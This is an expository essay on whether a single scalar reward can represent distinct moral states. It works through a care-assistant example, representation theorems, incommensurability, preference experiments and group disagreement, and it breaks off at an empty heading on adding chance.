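# Whether a Scalar Reward Function Can Represent Distinct Moral States

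## Reward functions, moral states and what it means to collapse them

Reinforcement learning trains machines by scoring what they do. A designer writes a scalar reward function, a rule that assigns a single real number to each outcome or each step of behaviour. A training procedure then changes the machine's behaviour to increase the expected reward. The rule is easy to write for a board game, because only winning counts. It is harder to write for a machine that deals with people, because the moral assessment of its actions may depend on both whom it helped and whom it deceived, and the rule has to combine all of that into one number.

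Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object that an agent with a scalar reward must pursue either one of several competing objectives or a scalarised combination of them, most often a weighted sum, and they think this raises the risk of unethical behaviour. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) take neither side and work out what conditions goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. The disagreement is partly about mathematics and partly about the word "represent", which can mean at least four different things.

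### How a reward steers behaviour

The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At any moment the environment is in some state, described by a list of variables such as the position of a robot's arm or the words of a conversation so far. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes the reward function as having three inputs: the current state, the action and the resulting state. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

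In a Markov decision process, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, write the process as five parts: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less. The return is the discounted total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 2 on successive steps give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62.

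Because the return depends partly on chance, the agent can maximise only its expected value, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. If the return has a one-in-four chance of being 8 and is otherwise 0, its expected value is 2. An optimiser is any procedure, including reinforcement learning, that changes behaviour to raise expected reward.

A state may list thousands of variables, but a scalar reward is a single number. Even if the agent observes every variable and can easily tell a plan that includes a lie from one that doesn't, the two plans can earn the same reward.

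### A care assistant with four options

For example, a care assistant program that looks after a patient at home can bring about one of four outcomes. The moral assessment of each outcome depends on two features, the amount of help the patient gets (h) and the amount of deception (d), such as telling him that a sedative is a vitamin. A moral state is an outcome together with its morally relevant features. The designer wants help and dislikes deception, and so sets the reward at r = h − 3d. Suppose the moral value of an outcome is really v = h − 6d, so that deception is twice as bad as the designer assumed.

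| Outcome | Help h | Deception d | Reward r = h − 3d | Moral value v = h − 6d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: honest, no help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M: honest, modest help | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| L: large help by deceiving | 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| S: smaller help by deceiving | 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

There is only one decision, so the return equals the reward. M and L both have a reward of 2, and N and S both have a reward of 0. An optimiser that maximises r has no basis for choosing M over L, even though their values under v differ by three units.

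A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same value. The function r is not injective, because it gives both M and L a reward of 2. All the outcomes that share one reward form a level set. If help and deception can take any value, the level sets of r are parallel lines. The level set for a reward of 2 is the line h = 3d + 2, which contains both M and L. Along this line, three more units of help make up for one more unit of deception.

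The reward also misorders one pair. L scores above N under r but below it under v, so the optimiser would deceive if modest honest help were unavailable. Misordering is a different fault from a tie, although here a single wrong weight produces both.

The 6 in v is stipulated, not derived from any ethical theory. Readers who disagree with it can change it and recalculate.

### Four things "represent" can mean

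The least demanding requirement is that different moral states get different numbers, which is injectivity again. Any labelling without ties meets it. For example, if N is labelled 1, M 2, L 3 and S 4, no two outcomes tie, but an optimiser that maximises the label picks S, the worst of the four.

Getting the order right is a stricter requirement, because one outcome must have a number at least as high as another's exactly when it is at least as good. The scores M 4, N 3, L 2, S 1 meet this requirement, as do v and any other scores that rank the four outcomes the same way. Order would be enough for an agent that always knew what its actions would cause.

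Agents seldom know which outcome an action will produce. An action usually leads to a lottery, a probability distribution over outcomes, so the distances between the numbers matter as well as their order. An agent might have to choose between N for certain and a plan with a 40 per cent chance of M and a 60 per cent chance of L. Under v, the plan is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2, which is more than N's 0. Under the scores from 4 down to 1, it is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, which is less than N's 3. The two scorings therefore rank the plan and N differently, even though they put the individual outcomes in the same order.

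Reinforcement learning maximises expected value, so in practice a reward has to put lotteries in the right order. Bowling and colleagues state this requirement in the classic form due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which one lottery has at least as high an expected utility as another exactly when it is at least as good. Such a utility function is unique up to a positive affine change, meaning that the only allowed changes are multiplying all its values by the same positive constant and adding a constant to them all. So 10v + 7 would serve as well as v, but the cube of v would not, even though it keeps the four outcomes in order.

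Even v does not record why a state is good or bad. It would give the same value, −1, to L and to an honest act that left the patient slightly worse off (h = −1, d = 0), so nobody could tell from the number that there had been a lie. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that we ordinarily think of an action as good in one respect and bad in another, as smoking a cigarette gives pleasure and damages health, whereas a reward signal has room for only one respect. They also expect a reason to be more than a number that can always be added to others, because reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms. In their example, a person breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. The person acts rightly but may still feel the need to apologise because of the outweighed promise. Adding the two considerations into a single total leaves no record of that promise.

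*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) formalizes this idea. It represents a moral theory by which properties of the options matter in a given context and how they matter. The framework also bears on what Dietrich and List call the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", which means roughly that what a theory permits and forbids does not settle which theory it is. One person may rank L below N because lies erode patients' trust, and another because lying wrongs a patient whatever the consequences, but the same v would fit both people's rankings.

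This loss need not matter for choosing between actions, since an optimiser with v would act well, but it does matter to anyone who has to check or correct the machine. A supervisor who sees only a reward of 2 cannot tell whether the assistant has been giving modest help or lying. Ghasemi and Crowley make the same criticism of single-objective rewards in general, arguing that they compress diverse moral considerations into one signal and can obscure the trade-offs.

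### Which ties are unavoidable

However many aspects moral states have, one can always give each state in a finite set its own number: 1, 2, 3 and so on. The same is true of a countable set, an infinite one whose members fit into an endless list. Suppose that help (h) and deception (d) take any whole-number values from zero up. The formula (h + d)(h + d + 1)/2 + d gives every pair a different whole number: 0 for N, 3 for M, 11 for S and 22 for L. This would be a terrible reward function because it ranks L highest, but it produces no ties. The only counting limit comes from hardware. A 32-bit number takes at most about 4.3 billion values, and there are vastly more possible forty-character replies than that.

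The counting argument also fails for continuous quantities. Georg Cantor showed in 1878 that the points of a square can be matched one-to-one with the points of a line. A rough version of his method is to write both coordinates as decimals and interleave the digits, so that h = 0.52 and d = 0.13 become 0.5123. However, a small change in a coordinate can make the interleaved number jump. If d stays at 0 while h rises through 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999, the interleaved number approaches 0.40909…, then jumps to 0.5 when h reaches 0.5.

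Such jumps make a poor reward because nobody can measure help exactly, and an error in the tenth decimal place should not noticeably change the score. Designers therefore tend to want a continuous function, whose value changes only a little when its inputs change a little. But no continuous function maps a square one-to-one into a line.

If all points of the square have the same score, they all tie. Otherwise, there are two points, A and B, with different scores. Let c be the number halfway between those scores, and consider two paths from A to B that meet only at their ends. Because the score is continuous, each path has a point between A and B with the score c. These two points are different, and they tie. Any continuous score of two continuous considerations must therefore have ties.

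Rankings can collapse distinct states even when they use no numbers. *Binary Relations in Mathematical Economics* (Khan and Uyanık, 2020) revisits a theorem about such rankings that Samuel Eilenberg published in 1941. Eilenberg asked when a connected space, one that does not split into separate pieces, has a ranking that is continuous, complete (it compares every pair), transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z) and free of ties. He proved that such a ranking exists exactly when the set of all ordered pairs of different points does split into separate pieces. This set splits for a line, because the first point is either left or right of the second, and the points cannot slide from one arrangement to the other without colliding. On a square, the two points can move around each other and swap places, so the set is connected and no such ranking exists.

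A committee that ranked outcomes by discussion, without using numbers, would also run into ties if it compared everything consistently and tiny differences never made its ranking jump. Khan and Uyanık read the result as a limit on agency: over a rich enough set of choices, an agent cannot be both consistent and extremely decisive. An agent can escape this limit by accepting jumps. A lexicographic order does this when it compares deception first and considers help only if deception is equal, but Vamplew and colleagues note that no scalar can represent such an order.

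### Harmless and harmful collapse

The proof shows that some outcomes must tie but not which ones, so the designer has some control over where the ties occur. Even v has ties, since it assigns 0 both to N and to an outcome with six units of help and one of deception. If 6 is the right weight for deception, those two outcomes are equally good and should get the same reward, so the collapse is harmless. Collapse is harmful when the states deserve different treatment, as M and L do, and "collapse" without an adjective means the harmful kind.

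Most harmless ties are between states that differ only in morally irrelevant details. Knoks and Slavkovik imagine someone deciding whether to give money to Doctors Without Borders. It matters to the decision that people are dying for lack of a doctor, but not that the doctors have brown eyes and an average height of 179 cm. A reward that varied with eye colour would avoid some ties but would be a worse reward. The requirement should therefore be that v(x) = v(y) whenever r(x) = r(y), rather than that r be injective. This means that v can be computed from r alone, as v = g(r) for some function g. In the earlier example no such g exists, because it would have to map a reward of 2 to both 2 and −1. For r to order states as v does, g must also be strictly increasing.

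Equal rewards can also hide the lack of a comparison between two outcomes. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana from having no preference at all. For the second case, they cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on virtues such as justice and mercy, which may not be comparable. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that writing a goal as a scalar reward rules out such cases. If a designer gives a just outcome and a merciful one the same reward because nobody knew how to compare them, the reward function still represents them as equally good, even though nobody judged them to be.

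Whether a tie does harm depends on the moral view behind v, and people hold different ones. If deception should have a weight of only 3, then r is exactly right, M and L are equally good, and both ties in the table are harmless. If only help counts, so that v = h, then M and L again deserve different treatment, but L is the better of the two. All three candidates for v are scalar functions, so the problem with the care assistant's reward was the weight of 3 it gave deception, not that it was a scalar.

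## Deciding which moral distinctions the reward must keep

A designer cannot avoid giving some different outcomes the same reward, but can choose which ones by a fairly mechanical method. The designer lists the features that bear on the moral assessment of an outcome, then compares outcomes two at a time and asks whether the difference between them should ever change what the agent does. If it never should, the two outcomes may share a reward. Otherwise, the reward has to separate them, and the designer also needs to say which is better and by how much.

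### Working through the pairs

The care assistant's four outcomes make six pairs, but a thousand outcomes would make 499,500. It is quicker to compare only outcomes that differ in a single feature, and then ask how much of one feature would make up for a unit of another. The care assistant's reward r gets the single-feature comparisons right but the trade-off wrong.

The word "ever" matters because two outcomes can be equally good and still call for different conduct later. Someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child owes an apology, while someone who saves a child on a free evening does not. The two rescues might deserve the same reward, but if the agent records only "child saved", it has no basis for apologising afterwards for the broken promise.

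Each answer should also state the context it applies to. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise a design that ranks its values in one fixed order, because philosophers generally accept that which of two moral factors matters more can change from one situation to another. For example, saving a child's life matters more than keeping a promise to meet for dinner, but keeping a promise to fetch someone's heart medicine may matter more than a child's wish for company.

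The list of moral distinctions should keep moral features separate from success at the task. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an experiment in which Noothigattu and colleagues taught a Pac-Man program to avoid eating ghosts. The rewards behind the "constrained" behaviour combined game points with penalties for eating ghosts, and Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis in that mixture for calling any of the program's behaviour moral.

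### Right, good, fitting and supported by reasons

A number can represent some kinds of moral differences better than others. Knoks and Slavkovik sort moral vocabulary into four main classes. Deontic terms, such as right, wrong, required and permissible, give verdicts on actions. Evaluative terms include good, bad, neutral and better than. Fittingness terms, such as justified and appropriate, apply to an agent's response to a situation. The fourth class is reasons, which are considerations that count for or against an action.

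Drawing on the philosopher Selim Berker, they contrast good and bad with right and wrong on five points:

| Property | Good and bad | Right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comes in degrees | Yes | No |
| Allows a neutral state | Yes | No |
| One is simply the absence of the other | No | Yes |
| The two are duals | No | Yes |
| Depends on the alternatives | Yes | No |

Duality is a logical link between concepts. "Required" and "permissible" are the clearest example, since telling the truth is required exactly when not telling it is impermissible. Knoks and Slavkovik may have swapped the two entries in the last row, because whether it is wrong to give a patient modest help seems to depend on whether the assistant could have given more, while the goodness of the modest help does not.

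A reward comes in degrees, so they conclude that it cannot represent a deontic category or fittingness. It can represent an amount of goodness or a reason, but only of a single kind. The distinction between right and wrong comes from maximising the reward, so an action counts as right if it belongs to the optimal policy, even if its own reward is negative and the benefit comes later.

This reading leaves little room for optional kindness. Suppose the care assistant can choose only between N (no help) and M (modest honest help). M is optimal under v, so N counts as wrong. Someone might instead think that helping is generous but not required, and scoring M above N cannot represent that view.

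Fittingness raises a different difficulty because it can depend on motive. A person may donate to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying or because it looks good, and only the first response is fitting. The action and its result can be identical in both cases, so a reward will give both donations the same number unless the state includes the motive. A designer who cares about motives must first find a way to measure them.

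Knoks and Slavkovik find it tempting to identify reasons with the morally relevant features of a situation, and they expect an explanation of an overall verdict to cite those reasons. It therefore makes sense to keep the list of these features even after the reward has combined them into a single number.

### Recasting a moral theory as a ranking

Some designers will start from rules, such as never deceiving the patient, without a ranking of outcomes. Philosophers use a technique called consequentialising to turn such rules into a ranking. They describe each outcome so that it includes the facts the rules depend on, such as whether the patient was deceived, and then rank the outcomes so that the permissible actions are exactly those with the best available outcome.

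Suppose a rule forbids the care assistant to lie even when one lie would prevent two lies by other machines. If outcomes were ranked only by the number of lies, the assistant should lie. A consequentialiser instead treats "this assistant lied" as part of the outcome and ranks every outcome with that feature below every outcome without it. An assistant that seeks the best outcome will then obey the rule. If this technique worked for every moral theory, each theory would have a ranking that reproduces its verdicts.

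Campbell Brown's "Consequentialize This" (2011) argues that some moral theories cannot be represented as forms of consequentialism. Brown divides consequentialism into three conditions and describes moral theories that violate each. The first, agent neutrality, requires everyone to share the same ranking of outcomes. The second rules out moral dilemmas by requiring that some option always be permissible. The third, dominance, roughly requires verdicts in different choice situations to fit together as they would if a single ranking produced them all.

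Agent neutrality causes a reward designer the least trouble, because a reward belongs to one agent and can depend on that agent's own actions. Dilemmas are a real limit, because any finite set of options has a highest reward. If the care assistant can choose only L or S, both of which involve deception, a strict theory may hold that either would be wrong, but maximising v makes L the right choice.

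A rescue case from the philosopher Joe Horton shows why it is hard to rank acts consistently across situations. Two children are about to be crushed, and you can do nothing or sacrifice your arms to save one or both. Many people think that you may do nothing, but that it would be wrong to save only one. If only one child could be saved, however, saving that child and doing nothing would both be permissible. A single ranking covering both situations would have to put doing nothing level with saving one child, and also above it.

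A reward can avoid this contradiction if the state records which rescues were possible, since it can then score "saved one" differently in the two situations. This requires a longer list of features. Recasting the theory this way also preserves only its verdicts, not its reasons for them.

### When neither outcome is better

For some pairs of outcomes, the designer may be unable to say which is better. Philosophers discuss such cases as incommensurability, a term that Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says covers a "jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, oatmeal may clearly be a better breakfast than cereal, but nobody can say how much better. In the stronger sense, which Joseph Raz uses, the two options cannot be ranked at all. Even the weaker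 sense is a problem for a reward function, because choices between lotteries depend on how far apart the values are.

The usual argument that the stronger kind exists is the small-improvement argument. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies it to Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must either join the Free French forces (A) or stay with his elderly mother (B). The student judges neither option better. A third option, A+, is the same as A except that he could contribute slightly more to the war, so A+ is better than A. If A and B were equal, A+ would also be better than B. But the student still doesn't find A+ better than B, so A and B are not equal. A therefore seems to be neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

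Giving A and B the same reward misrepresents this situation, because if A+ gets a slightly higher reward, the optimiser will always choose A+ over B.

Ruth Chang thinks that many such options are still comparable, through a fourth relation called parity. Her examples include Mozart and Michelangelo, and careers in accounting and skydiving. To show that the two artists are comparable, she starts with a terrible painter, who is plainly worse than Mozart. She then imagines improving the painter in small steps, each in only one respect, until he matches Michelangelo. If no such step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart. *Parity and Comparability* objects that this premise may beg the question, since anyone who believes in incomparability can say that it begins at one of the steps.

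Another reply, the epistemic view, is that a correct ranking exists but we don't know it. The small-improvement argument depends on A+ not being better than B, but the student's hesitation may show only that he can't tell whether it is. Wang answers that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare. Even then, he might not know how much weight each consequence deserves. Wang calls the epistemic view a minority position and leaves the case against it to other work. Others hold that "better than" is vague, as "tall" is, and that hard pairs are its borderline cases.

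A designer can look for hard pairs without settling this dispute. Wang borrows a model from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, on which two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either one. Suppose that any weight from 4 to 7 is a permissible penalty for a unit of deception. The care assistant's outcome L (5 units of help and 1 of deception) is then worth between −2 and 1. M is worth 2 at every weight, so it clearly beats L. N is worth 0, which is less than L at a weight of 4 and more at a weight of 7, so the choice between N and L is hard. It remains hard if the help in L rises from 5 to 5.5, as in the small-improvement argument. L beats N at every permissible weight only if it provides more than 7 units of help.

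The dispute also matters when the designer decides what to do about the pair. Further enquiry could reveal the right weight if it is merely unknown, but not if there isn't one. In that case, somebody has to choose a weight or hand the choice to a person.

### Why a maximising agent finds no choice hard

Wang argues that agents built as optimisers cannot identify hard choices. An agent with a scalar reward compares two numbers, so one option is always better or the two are equal. An agent can instead keep its objectives separate and list the Pareto-optimal options, those that no alternative improves on in one respect without being worse in another. But the list also includes easy choices. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto-optimal, because the second option does better on the objective of having cake. The list also doesn't show whether two options are equal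 or incommensurable.

An agent may give its options equal probability because it is uncertain or because the options are equal in value, so randomness in its behaviour is no better a signal.

Wang sees three practical problems here. First, even if every ethicist agreed, with certainty, that no single set of weights is correct, an agent with one fixed set would fail to match that shared judgment. Second, people may distrust an agent that finds Sartre's dilemma easy. Third, training data records the same choice whether someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona already preferred it, picked arbitrarily, or formed the preference only while deliberating.

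Language models can generate text describing a choice as hard, but Wang regards this as imitating a decision-maker by predicting text. That answer is less convincing for language-model agents that act on their users' behalf. The claim about optimisers is also narrower than it looks, because Wang's proposed remedy is built from them. Several reward models with slightly different weights evaluate the same options, and the agent treats the choice as hard if their evaluations conflict. The agent itself would then be carrying out the calculation with weights from 4 to 7. This would probably be slower and more expensive, and Wang has not tested it.

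Wang also doesn't want every hard choice to go back to a person, since a self-driving car that kept handing over control would be dangerous. Where time allows, people can make the hard choice in advance. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers, which differed in total deaths, regional fairness and transport distance. Policymakers can use the results to rule out any policy that is worse than another in some respect and better in none, then choose among the rest. The chosen policy then ranks patients automatically.

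### How often people cannot rank two options

Economists have looked in the laboratory for pairs of options that people cannot rank, mostly using bets for money. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) gave participants 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Urn A's mixture was known and went from all red to all black in steps of five balls, while urn B's was unknown and stayed the same. Participants won €15 if the ball drawn was the colour they had chosen. They could also answer "indifferent", in which case the urn was picked at random.

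Under the standard models, someone who can rank every pair should be indifferent at most once, at the point where Urn A becomes exactly as attractive as Urn B. Cettolin and Riedl excluded people who had made plainly inferior choices. Of the remaining 35 participants, 48 per cent chose indifference at least twice. In a separate experiment, where a guaranteed €7.50 replaced Urn B, 90 per cent chose indifference at most once, so simple mistakes are an unlikely explanation for the repeated indifference.

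Some people may just like leaving things to chance. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added a test to distinguish this from incomplete preferences. About half the participants again departed from the standard pattern. Of these, about half behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both descriptions. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, later found that under 15 per cent of observations fitted a genuine preference for randomising. This weakens the randomising explanation, although noisy choices remain a possible one.

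Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 online participants more directly, by having them compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $9 if it wasn't and $11 if it was, and another paid $14 or $2. Participants could say that they preferred one gamble, ranked the two equally, or didn't know how they ranked them. An algorithm ignored the "don't know" answers and used the rest to predict which of two other gambles each participant would want. Participants then received the payout from the predicted choice.

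Thirty-nine per cent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. When Nielsen and Rigotti put similar questions to new participants and stated the probabilities, 37 per cent still answered "don't know" at least once, so uncertainty about the odds was not the main cause. People also gave this answer for gambles that were further apart than those they ranked the same. When everyone made the same comparisons without the options "don't know" and "the same", their choices violated transitivity far more often.

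Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, point out that this payment scheme does not guarantee honest answers. In their experiment, 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger, and 42 per cent made choices in at least three rounds that even very permissive models of complete preferences could not explain. The share was 30 per cent among those who passed every attention check. Such choices were more common for pairs of rectangles than for pairs of squares (28 against 19 per cent), although people were about equally good at spotting the larger shape in both cases. Comparing rectangles requires weighing two side lengths instead of one, so having more than one attribute may itself make options harder to rank.

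In the study closest to moral assessment, *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own situation with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations. About 26 per cent said at least once that they couldn't make the comparison. The answers gave each person a range of well-being instead of a single figure, so a complete ranking depended on which part of the range the researchers used. Of the people in the bottom tenth when ranked by the lower end of their range, only 42 per cent were still there when ranked by the upper end. Burone and Decancq conclude that there is no neutral way to complete the ranking.

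None of these experiments asked for moral judgments, so their percentages may not apply to moral choices. The experiments do suggest that people who compare outcomes to define a reward function should have separate answers for "equally good" and "I can't rank these". If they must pick a winner, the data will contain preferences they don't have.

### When groups disagree about the distinctions

So far we have assumed that the designer has one set of answers, but groups may disagree even about whether two outcomes differ morally. Suppose the care assistant can give a medicine in a capsule made with pork gelatine or in a plant-based one. Some patients see no moral difference, while others object to the pork for religious reasons. If everything else is equal, scoring the plant-based capsule higher respects the objection without making the indifferent patients worse off. This is a reason to keep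 any distinction that some affected group considers important. The choice is harder when groups want opposite things, because no single ordering suits them all.

*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) models moral conflicts between groups. Each group marks every action in a given context as acceptable (1) or unacceptable (0), and a policy is universally aligned if it takes only actions that every group accepts. The paper argues that moral disagreement makes universal alignment impossible, but this is true only where no action is acceptable to everyone. For example, if one group accepts both M and L and another accepts only M, they disagree about L, but an agent that always chooses M satisfies both.

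They also consider N groups that each fully accept a different action and give every other action a low score ε. If the agent chooses among the N actions with equal probability, each group's expected score is ε + (1 − ε)/N. With ε = 0.1 and four groups, that is 0.325, so the policy satisfies none of them if every group requires at least 0.4. But the equal split is a choice about fairness. Maximising total acceptance does not require it, because always taking one group's favourite action gives the same total and satisfies that group completely.

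Habib and colleagues recommend collecting sets of acceptable actions and vetoes instead of strict pairwise comparisons. A designer could then at least check whether a compromise like M exists before averaging the groups' scores.

### Whether human values have only a few dimensions

All this advice tends to lengthen the list of features. An online essay, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, takes the opposite view, that human values are learnable only because evolution compressed them into a few dimensions. It relies on a result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng about learning from expert demonstrations. If k is the number of features, γ the discount factor, ε the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance of failure, then a sufficient number of demonstrations is

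m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))².

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations as enough for ten features and about 21 billion as enough for a thousand. The essay treats these as the numbers needed, and considers 20 billion hopeless and 120 million possibly within reach. A learner might manage with far fewer, so the formula cannot show that complex values are unlearnable.

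The essay also cites work on decomposed reward models, which apply principal component analysis to the differences between a language model's internal representations of preferred and rejected answers. The analysis finds the directions in which these differences vary most, and each direction serves as a separate reward. Among the first 100 of 2,048 such rewards, most that performed well came before number 40. The essay quotes another study in which four components with about 15 per cent of the variance reproduced nearly the whole effect of preference training.

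A commenter on the essay objects that a single direction inside a model may stand for something complicated. A model probably has only a few directions for "elephant" too, but you could not explain elephants with one number to an alien who had never heard of them. The direction works only because the model has already learned a great deal. A commenter replies that a model which fits into about eight gigabytes already contains a decent approximation of goodness, so the concept can't be unlimited in size. Another objection is that simple innate rewards can produce complicated values, because people also learn from complicated experience.

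Even if the essay is right that values have only a few dimensions, that makes them easier to learn but doesn't make one number enough to represent them. The care assistant has only two features, yet its reward gives M and L the same score. The largest principal components also mostly capture differences that are common in the data. A grave but rare wrong, such as passing off a sedative as a vitamin, may account for so little of the variation that a designer who kept only those components would lose it. The same problem affects the essay's proposed test, which measures how well a growing number of pairwise comparisons predicts people's other answers. If values have about ten dimensions, the essay predicts that the improvement will level off at around 150 comparisons, but rare distinctions would barely affect that curve.

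## Testing whether one number can rank the outcomes

Numbers can reproduce a designer's comparisons of outcomes only if those comparisons meet three conditions. The ranking must be complete and transitive, it must not draw more distinctions than the real numbers can represent, and it must rank uncertain prospects by the average value of their outcomes. There is a theorem for each condition, and for each there are plausible moral views that fail it.

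### Completeness and transitivity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that a utility function can represent a ranking of finitely many options, with no element of chance, exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. One such function scores each outcome by the number of outcomes, itself included, that it is at least as good as. For the care assistant ranked by v, this produces the earlier scores from 4 down to 1. Conversely, any ranking derived from numbers is complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is.

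Completeness fails if some choices, such as that of Sartre's student, involve options that nobody can rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether such gaps exist depends partly on what a preference is. Anyone who always chooses something has complete preferences if preferences are just choices, but may lack some preferences if they are judgments. A trained machine always does something, so its behaviour will seem to reflect a complete ranking even where the moral ranking has a gap. Many decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey and allow gaps, provided that one could fill them without breaking any other requirement, such as transitivity.

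Transitivity can fail when different features matter most in different comparisons. For example, speed might matter most when you compare car A with car B, safety when you compare B with C, and beauty when you compare A with C. Larry Temkin sees no reason why A must then be better than C if A is better than B and B is better than C. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with, and that if the context does change the option, the description should include the context. A reward designer who follows Broome would add features to the state, as in Horton's rescue case.

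The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but prefers A to C. Starting with A, it will swap A for B and B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. It ends up with A again, but with less money. Gustafsson (2022) argues that money pumps support every axiom of expected utility theory. But a money pump only shows that acting on cyclic preferences loses money, so a designer can't use it to decide which judgment in the cycle to give up.

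Some cycles come from moral judgments that most people find hard to abandon. Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) builds on impossibility theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. A simple case, descended from Derek Parfit's work, has three populations:

- A has 100 people at a high welfare level of 10.
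- A+ has the same 100 people at level 11, plus 100,000 others whose lives are worth living, at level 1.
- Z has all 100,100 people at level 2.

A+ seems better than A, since it improves the life of everyone in A and adds only lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, since it has more total welfare, a higher average and perfect equality. But most people think A, with its few excellent lives, is better than Z, so no scalar can agree with all three judgments.

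Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people should not have a totally ordered objective, and turns the impossibility results into results about how much uncertainty an objective needs. One option is to leave some pairs unranked. At least two of the three pairs in the cycle must be unranked, because any two of the judgments settle the third pair by transitivity. For example, if Z ranks above A+ and A+ ranks above A, then Z must rank above A. The other option is to spread probability over several complete rankings. Every complete ranking contradicts at least one judgment in the cycle, so the probabilities of contradicting each judgment add up to at least 1. In a cycle of n judgments, at least one must therefore have a probability of 1/n or more of being contradicted, which is a third in this example.

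This is a good reason to distrust a designer who is certain of every intuition, but a weaker reason to give up scalars. Total utilitarians accept that Z is better than A, and one number can represent their ranking. The theorems also concern choices that change who will exist, which a home care assistant will rarely face. And a machine that does have to choose between A and Z needs some way to decide, even if its objective doesn't rank them.

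### When there are too few numbers

With infinitely many outcomes, a complete and transitive ranking may still have no utility function. The test, named after the economist Gérard Debreu, is whether the outcomes contain a countable order-dense subset. This is a list of reference outcomes z₁, z₂, z₃, … such that whenever x is better than y, at least one reference outcome ranks between them or level with one of them. Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, describes the existence of such a list as necessary and sufficient for a utility function.

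The list is enough because we can use it to give every outcome a score. An outcome x gets 1/2ⁿ for each zₙ that it is at least as good as, and another 1/2ⁿ if it is strictly better than zₙ. The total is never more than 2. If x is better than y, x gets every term that y gets, and the reference outcome between them adds at least one more to x's score.

The standard ranking that fails is a lexicographic order on the plane, such as the one that puts avoiding deception before helping. Suppose that deception and help can both take any real value from zero up. Mark Dean's lecture notes, *Utility Maximization 2*, contain a short proof that no function u can represent such an order:

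1. For each level of deception a, take one outcome with 1 unit of help and another with 2. The outcome with more help is better, so u must give it a higher number. Level a therefore takes up an interval on the number line, running from the lower number to the higher.
2. At any lower level of deception b, both outcomes are better than both outcomes at a. The interval for b therefore lies entirely above the interval for a, and no two levels have overlapping intervals.
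3. Every interval contains a rational number, which is a fraction of two whole numbers. Since the intervals don't overlap, each level of deception gets a different fraction.
4. There are too few fractions for this. One can write all the fractions in an endless list, but not all the real numbers. Given any list of decimals, one can write a new decimal that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on.

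The proof does not require u to be continuous, so it also rules out discontinuous functions. Interleaving the digits of help and deception gives every state its own number but cannot rank the states in this order.

However, the argument needs uncountably many levels of deception. Dean also proves that a complete and transitive ranking of a countable set always has a utility function, and for a lexicographic order, only the first consideration has to be countable. If the designer counts deception in whole lies, the formula u = −d + h/(1 + h) works. The second term stays below 1 however much help there is, so help can never make up for a lie. The claim that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order is therefore too strong. Computers store only finitely many values, so on a computer one number can always represent the order, although the differences can become very small. Under this formula,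 going from 1,000 to 1,001 units of help adds only about a millionth to u.

A designer who needs the full lexicographic order can use several numbers. *The Foundations of Utility* (Chipman, 1960) shows that vectors of real numbers, compared lexicographically, can represent any ordering of alternatives.

### Adding chance

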